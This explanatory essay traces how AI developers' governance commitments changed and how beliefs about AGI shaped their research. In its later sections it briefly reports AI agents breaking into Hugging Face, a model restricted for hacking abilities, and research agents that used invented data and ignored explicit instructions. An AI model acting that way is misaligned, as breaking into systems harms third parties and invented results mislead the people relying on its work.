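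OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each later investor, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Altman said in 2021 that it had fallen to single digits. A later rule change let caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have raised a 100x cap to 207x after four years. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025.

By that time the cap was close to limiting investors' returns. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. If an early investor had bought in at a $3 billion valuation and later share sales had halved their percentage stake, the stake would have been worth 142 times its original price. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have been entitled to anything above the cap.

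### A contract that had to define AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI. The founders did not want any investor to have rights to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces what later happened to this restriction.

A lot of money now depended on the meaning of AGI, which OpenAI's charter had defined only loosely. According to documents reported by The Information, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This made the clause nearly harmless to Microsoft, which would lose its rights only when the technology could generate all the money it was owed. The definition also had little to do with generality, since a very profitable narrow system could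 meet it even when a highly capable general system that cost too much to run could not.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies confirmed these arrangements in February 2026.

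Two months later they dropped them. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) links the revision to Amazon, which had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and wanted to host some of its work.

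When Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" in September 2026, his statement had no legal effect. A formal declaration a year earlier could have cost Microsoft some of its rights. OpenAI's leaders can now use the term without starting a dispute with a major shareholder, which is one more reason not to read much into the announcement.

### What nonprofit control was worth

The nonprofit board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The 2019 rules gave investors no vote on such a decision, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days with a mostly new board. The employees also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of their shares that valued it at about $86 billion.

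State law was a stronger constraint. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to remove the for-profit company from the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

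The restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the shares and Microsoft with 27%. The Foundation still appoints the company's board, so Fortune (2026) confuses ownership with control when it describes the restructuring as giving up 74% of control. Fortune also counts six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine tax filings. Willison's separate comparison of the wording finds that OpenAI added "safely" in 2022 and removed every reference to safety in the filing for 2024.

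Musk asked a court to decide whether all this broke the promises of 2015. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and he accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from a charity. After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a jury rejected his claims in about two hours on May 18, 2026, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late. Its finding was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB reports in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

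According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. The emails make it hard to argue that Musk first learned of the change after those dates. In March 2019, Altman sent him an advance copy of the capped-profit announcement, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

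The verdict therefore leaves open whether the founders misused Musk's donations and broke their promises. The court would have decided this had he sued in time, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit. Musk said he would appeal.

### DeepMind's bargain with Google

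Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. They sold the company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. In return they asked for an ethics board and a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a signed agreement gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

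Google never disclosed who was on the board. According to press accounts, it met once, in 2015, at Musk's company SpaceX, a few months before he helped launch OpenAI. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legally independent structure, closer to a nonprofit, within Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and in 2025 it dropped its company-wide pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

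In 2017 OpenAI's founders wrote to one another about the danger that Demis Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". At the time, Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founders were trying to keep AGI from belonging to a single company. The two groups' safeguards did little to reassure each other, and their ambitions gave each other a reason to hurry.

Google could afford to refuse DeepMind's request. In an email to Musk, the researcher Andrej Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, not counting computing. That was little more than 1% of Alphabet's profit of about $20 billion. DeepMind needed no outside investors, but it also had no other source of money to bargain with.

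### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about direction and safety. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the work on scaling laws, so they knew that competing would take a lot of money. Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation, not a nonprofit. In 2023 it announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company.

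The trust is to keep its power when Anthropic goes public, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Its five trustees elect and can remove a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. If fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' special share disappears.

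This protects Anthropic from outside investors far better than the 2019 rules protected OpenAI, but it does much less to protect anyone from the founders. OpenAI's founders had refused to give Musk more than half of the shares because they thought no one person should control AGI. At Anthropic seven people hold the majority, which is safer than one, but they are old colleagues and two of them are brother and sister. The trustees are the main check on the founders but have yet to publicly overrule them on anything important.

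Anthropic's other early commitment was its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. The company promised to match its safeguards to what its models could do, and to pause training if the safeguards fell behind. A later version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to make two years of progress, at the past rate, in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35).

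The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping would achieve little if less careful developers carried on, and committed instead to publishing regular risk reports and safety plans. Later that year it told investors that it had crossed the threshold for accelerated research.

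Anthropic's argument for the change is reasonable, but the founders could have made it in 2023, when they already had competitors. The difference in 2026 was that keeping the pledge would soon be expensive.

### Which commitments held

| Commitment | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI: no need for financial return (2015) | Rewritten in 2019 and again in 2025 |
| OpenAI: nonprofit control | Bound the 2025 restructuring, but failed to keep Altman out in 2023 |
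| OpenAI: stop and assist a rival (2018) | Lapsed |
| OpenAI: cap on profits (2019) | Loosened, then abolished in 2025 |
| OpenAI: AGI outside Microsoft's rights (2019) | Rewritten twice, then dropped in 2026 |
| DeepMind: ethics board (2014) | Lapsed after one reported meeting |
| DeepMind: independence from Google | Never granted |
| Anthropic: trust elects most of the board (2023) | Still in force, and kept in the 2026 filing to list shares |
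| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind (2023) | Bound one release in a small way, rewritten in 2026 |

The commitments that lasted gave someone outside management a legal power, such as an attorney general's power to sue a charity or the votes held by Anthropic's trustees. Where a company was the only judge of its own promise, it changed the promise or forgot it. The Microsoft clause is a partial exception. It was an enforceable contract, but the parties to a contract can change it if they both agree, and in April 2026 both preferred other terms.

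Forecasters who give the earliest dates assume that nobody will deliberately slow development. Companies' own pledges are weak grounds for allowing for a slowdown, and laws, or trustees prepared to use their votes, would be better ones.

### Did the need for money decide everything?

A simpler explanation is that training large models costs billions of dollars, only investors have that much, and investors won't accept many limits. On this view, the founders' ideals didn't shape their companies' structure. The timing of OpenAI's changes supports this explanation. OpenAI created the capped-profit company when donations ran short. In 2025, the investor SoftBank made part of a huge investment conditional on restructuring by the end of the year, and OpenAI removed the cap that October. The Microsoft clause disappeared soon after Amazon's $50 billion offer.

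OpenAI remains under financial pressure. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that the company expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June but said it might stay private for longer.

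OpenAI's need for money came from its ambition to build AGI. The Allen Institute for AI, which opened in Seattle a year before OpenAI, is still a nonprofit. It does respected research but never set out to beat Google to AGI, so it never needed $50 billion a year. In his memo, Sutskever first described what it would take to build AGI, then asked for money.

The need for capital also doesn't explain why the founders turned some of it down. Musk, OpenAI's largest donor in 2017, offered to keep funding it if he could have control. By OpenAI's own account, merging with Tesla would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget. A group that cared only about funding would have accepted one of these offers.

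The price of chips doesn't fully explain how AI companies are structured, because companies with nearly the same costs ended up with very different structures. DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, a foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and trustees elect most of Anthropic's. Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status the following year.

Money seems to explain the direction of most of the changes, since nearly all of them removed a limit on investors or on growth. The founders' ideas about AGI explain why those limits existed and why a few remain. There is less evidence about DeepMind and Anthropic than about OpenAI, whose founders had to hand over their emails in court.

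Anthropic will be the next test of whether a founder's caution can survive pressure from shareholders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models weeks before the company filed to sell shares, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*. The sale could reportedly raise as much as $100 billion. People who buy shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars are paying for rapid growth, and a slowdown would cost both them and the founders money.

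## How did early beliefs about general AI shape what developers built?

The beliefs that led founders to set up unusual companies also affected their research. DeepMind started with games, OpenAI moved from games and robots to language, and several companies then prioritized coding. Their leaders have explained each choice as a step towards general AI, but people often credit themselves with foresight they didn't have. A belief is more likely to have caused a choice if someone stated it beforehand and developers with other beliefs chose differently.

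### Games as a route to generality

Shane Legg had a definition of intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, who had supervised his doctorate, defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum over all the environments μ that a computer could produce:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V is the total reward it can expect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate this sum, because there is no general way to find K. But the definition suggests a research programme of building one learner and testing it in as many different environments as possible.

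Old video games are a ready supply of worlds for testing general agents. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues offered hundreds of Atari 2600 games for this purpose in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). A later review, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), notes that the number of papers using the games then "exploded", and DeepMind's were the best known.

DeepMind's Atari system, DQN, received only the picture on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, its neural network estimated how many points would follow. After each move, training pushed that estimate towards:

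points just won + γ × (the best estimate for the next screen)

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so early points count for more than late ones. Over millions of moves, this rule passes credit for a point back to the earlier moves that made it possible. It works badly when points are very rare. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with long stretches in which the player earns no points.

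In a talk at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published, Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind's system at first couldn't win a single point at Pong for what felt like six months, while the company was running through its couple of million dollars of funding. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games.

DeepMind's founders believed in general AI before they chose to work on games. In 2010 they were telling investors that they meant to "solve intelligence", and the investors were mostly confused. Games also had practical advantages, since they are cheap to run and have scores, and Hassabis had designed them for a living. In an interview excerpted in O'Reilly's *Demis Hassabis*, he said, "Games are just our training domain," and DeepMind moved on once they had served their purpose. Hassabis says that it started AlphaFold, its protein-structure project, as soon as the team came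 back from AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The belief was also partly wrong. DeepMind's method was general, but it trained a separate copy of DQN for each game, and each copy played only that game. Hassabis had also expected a system to need experience of acting in a world before it could master language. He told the Stanford audience that learning language from the internet alone was probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years.

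DeepMind then used the language-model method to train its agents. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was trained on 604 tasks by predicting the next item in recordings, such as a word or a button press. DeepMind still wanted to build one general agent, but it had changed how it trained one. Gato mostly imitated skilled players instead of learning from its own score.

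### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI's early research was much like DeepMind's. OpenAI released a set of game environments in 2016, trained a team of networks that later beat the world champions at Dota 2, and taught a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube. Language was a smaller project. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favourable. They hadn't trained it to do that, so prediction alone seemed to teach a network something about meaning.

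OpenAI's leaders believed in scaling up neural networks before they decided to focus on language. Ilya Sutskever told a conference in 2014 that a very big network with a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed, though for a while in 2016 he put more weight on ideas. In a 2017 memo asking for more chips, he predicted convincing chatbots, but also solved robotics, victories in programming contests and a proof of an old mathematical conjecture.

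In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, reported in "AI and Compute" that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. The largest run in their data was for AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. Their evidence supported spending more on computation but gave no particular reason to use it for language.

OpenAI's language models then grew quickly:

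| Model | Announced | Adjustable numbers | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 13x |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 117x |

The biggest jump, to GPT-3, came after Kaplan and colleagues had measured scaling laws on small models, so OpenAI had some evidence that it would work, but it was still a bold choice. Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind all three models, and had far more chips, so it could have built something like GPT-3 first. But its largest comparable language model had 11 billion adjustable numbers when OpenAI announced GPT-3. Google seems to have lacked OpenAI's conviction that a much bigger model would be worth the money.

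OpenAI disbanded its robotics team around 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said he still believed in its approach for a robotics company, but that for building AGI it lacked some components, and other fields had much more data. So the goal of AGI influenced the decision. OpenAI was willing to spend heavily on one approach because it believed in scale, and the results of its experiments persuaded it to choose language.

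### Why several companies put coding first

The idea that AI could build better AI long predates today's companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes I. J. Good's 1964 prediction that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". If Good was right, a developer should teach AI to program and run experiments before teaching it to practise law, because an AI that can do research could help with everything else.

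OpenAI's first coding product began when its staff noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs, though they hadn't trained it to. They then trained a related model, Codex, on public code, and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub turned it into a paid assistant. A company with no interest in AGI could have chosen coding just because programmers will pay for such tools and code is well suited to reinforcement learning. By November 2025 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

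A good coding agent can both automate research and bring in revenue, so it is hard to tell which motive led a company to build one. How much the company uses its own agents is some evidence of its motives. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent work a day at the prices customers pay. By October, according to OpenAI's November update, the median was $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, and the heaviest tenth of users were above $23,000 a day. The agents cost OpenAI less than the list price to run, and the spending may make sense even if general AI never arrives. But chips were scarce, and OpenAI could have used more of them to serve customers.

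By late 2025, automating research was an explicit aim at OpenAI. Sam Altman called it the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that it had become the company's "North Star", combining its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability. Explaining the first coding products of 2021 by the same aim looks more like hindsight.

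Anthropic predicted in an investor presentation, reported in 2023, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This was nearly two years before it launched Claude Code. The presentation doesn't prove that Anthropic chose coding in order to automate research, but its leaders already expected an early lead to grow.

### Did OpenAI get its research intern?

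In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

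OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark, or a success rate for tasks that long. Its October figures stop at eight hours, where agents working alone succeeded 35% of the time. Extending the curve fitted to those figures earlier, with a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, gives a rough estimate for a task of three working days:

1 / (1 + (24/2.2)^0.66) ≈ 17%

This goes well beyond the data. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows for that, and human interns don't work alone either. But in March, Heaven had described the goal as an "autonomous" intern, and OpenAI hadn't met that standard.

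In a small internal poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). But a tool can be more useful than an intern without being able to do an intern's job, as the internet is for most researchers.

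In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton team including Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser describes a harder test. The team gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' human authors reviewed what the agents had written and rejected both results. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them because of poor or invented data. Both agents stopped with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

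The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a very small sample. The result counts mainly against the 2028 goal, since OpenAI's definition of an intern covers only well-defined tasks. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about exploration time and paper length, which would be a problem in an intern too.

OpenAI seems to have met a lenient version of its first goal, but no outsider has confirmed this. The second goal is much harder because the system would have to set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). There are early signs of progress. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his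 but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

### Developers with other beliefs

Yann LeCun's work followed from a different belief. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction, without labels or rewards, is the sponge and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top. In 2022, while at Meta, he published a plan for AI built around a world model, for the same reasons that he criticized language models.

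Meta's V-JEPA systems follow that plan. During training, part of a video is hidden, and the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part instead of its exact pixels. It can learn that a ball will fall without having to predict the position of every leaf in the background. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data.

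But LeCun's belief guided only a research group at Meta. Meta released its Llama language models while he was its chief AI scientist, and in 2025 it put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. That November, LeCun announced he would leave to pursue his research programme at his own company.

Microsoft turned to language models largely because it feared Google. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far ahead Google was in AI. The email, which became public in an antitrust case, discussed products such as search and automatic completion in Gmail. Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI the next month.

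Google rushed to release its own chatbot after ChatGPT's success. Hassabis says he would have preferred to develop AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took ten years longer. In the meantime, he would have released specialised systems such as AlphaFold. In his account, chatbots ended that plan because they turned language models into a product that companies could improve with engineering and money.

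By 2023, companies with very different beliefs about AGI were building similar systems. Google had been training larger and larger language models for its own products, so someone would probably have built an equivalent of GPT-3 without OpenAI. It might have taken another year or two, though that is a guess. Belief in AGI mattered most early on, when language models had few customers.

### How forecasts affect investment and racing

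Forecasts of general AI can affect how soon it is built. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They don't measure either effect, which is difficult to do.

Investment figures alone can't show whether beliefs about general AI shaped what developers built. According to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts of when general AI would arrive moved much earlier. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and could have caused both changes by impressing investors and researchers.

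Companies without products are a better test. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion. It had no revenue, so its investors were paying for Sutskever's reputation and the chance that he was right about superintelligence.

Short timelines also give companies a reason to race. If a developer expects AGI in ten years, three months of extra safety testing takes up 2.5% of the remaining time, and it can probably catch up. The same delay takes up a quarter of the remaining time if the developer expects AGI in one year. Hassabis calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because every laboratory would like the others to be careful, but any of them can gain by releasing its own model sooner.

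There is some direct evidence that leaders think this way. In a memo to Google's AI staff in February 2025, Sergey Brin wrote that the "final race to AGI is afoot" and recommended a 60-hour week. Because he wrote it for employees, the memo is harder to dismiss as a message for investors. Governments can respond similarly. In late 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

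### Do warnings slow development?

Warnings about general AI have sometimes encouraged people to build it. Someone who hears that a technology could decide the future may conclude that they should build it before someone worse does. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about general AI for over twenty years. In 2023 Sam Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, an early investor.

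In March 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading developers announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and set up his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

Warnings have done more to delay releases than to delay research. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading text, but it kept working on larger models in the meantime.

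Accidents seem to influence developers more than predictions do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. The work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, with the fastest growth after the break-in.

In August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities, but this had little effect on the company's total use of computing. In the research OpenAI analysed, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%. Restricting one model can make it safer to work on, but it may not slow a company's research much if the chips remain available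 for other work.

### Is AGI a bad goal?

Some researchers think the field shouldn't aim for AGI at all. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different aims and wrongly assume that they agree.
- **Bad science:** when the aim is vague, almost any result can count as progress.
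- **Presumed neutrality:** a definition that looks technical can hide a choice about which abilities matter.
- **Goal lottery:** luck or money can make a goal popular, as when profit becomes the measure of intelligence.
- **Generality debt:** developers put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will do everything.
- **Exclusion:** few people outside large companies can afford the computing, so others have little say in the goals.

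They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. Many researchers would probably sympathise, since 77% of respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

DeepMind's history supports part of this criticism. Its progress came through specific tasks, and AlphaFold, which Hassabis says three million researchers now use, is a specialised system. But DeepMind's ambition to build general AI led it to those tasks. Hassabis says that winning at Go was almost beside the point, and that he wanted a method that would work elsewhere. A vague long-term goal such as general AI does less harm when developers use it to choose precise tasks to work on in the short term.

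Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a related reply, that a better definition, such as DeepMind's levels, could fix the problem. They admit they can't rule this out, but they argue that people value AGI as a goal because it gives the field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that words like "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

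They argue for spreading resources more evenly but don't discuss a drawback. If the field had divided its computing among many approaches in 2020, OpenAI probably couldn't have trained GPT-3 when it did. In their favor, a field committed to one approach can miss a better one, as AI researchers did when they neglected neural networks for decades. LeCun's company slightly reduces that risk by pursuing a different approach.

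Other critics regard AGI as mainly a sales pitch. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calling AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". He calls AGI "deep hype", meaning promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them. This lets companies keep raising money for years.

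OpenAI's claim about its research intern gives him some support. Although that promise had a deadline, the company judged its own success and never published what would count as success. Willison suggested that recursive self-improvement is OpenAI's "new AGI", and its meaning is at least as easy to stretch as AGI's. Hassabis himself suspects that some of his rivals have ulterior motives for their statements, such as raising money.

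AGI was poor marketing in 2010, when the idea puzzled investors and DeepMind had to survive on a couple of million dollars. The idea also shaped research when neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had much to sell. It led DeepMind to train agents on Atari games and was part of the reason OpenAI gave up robotics.
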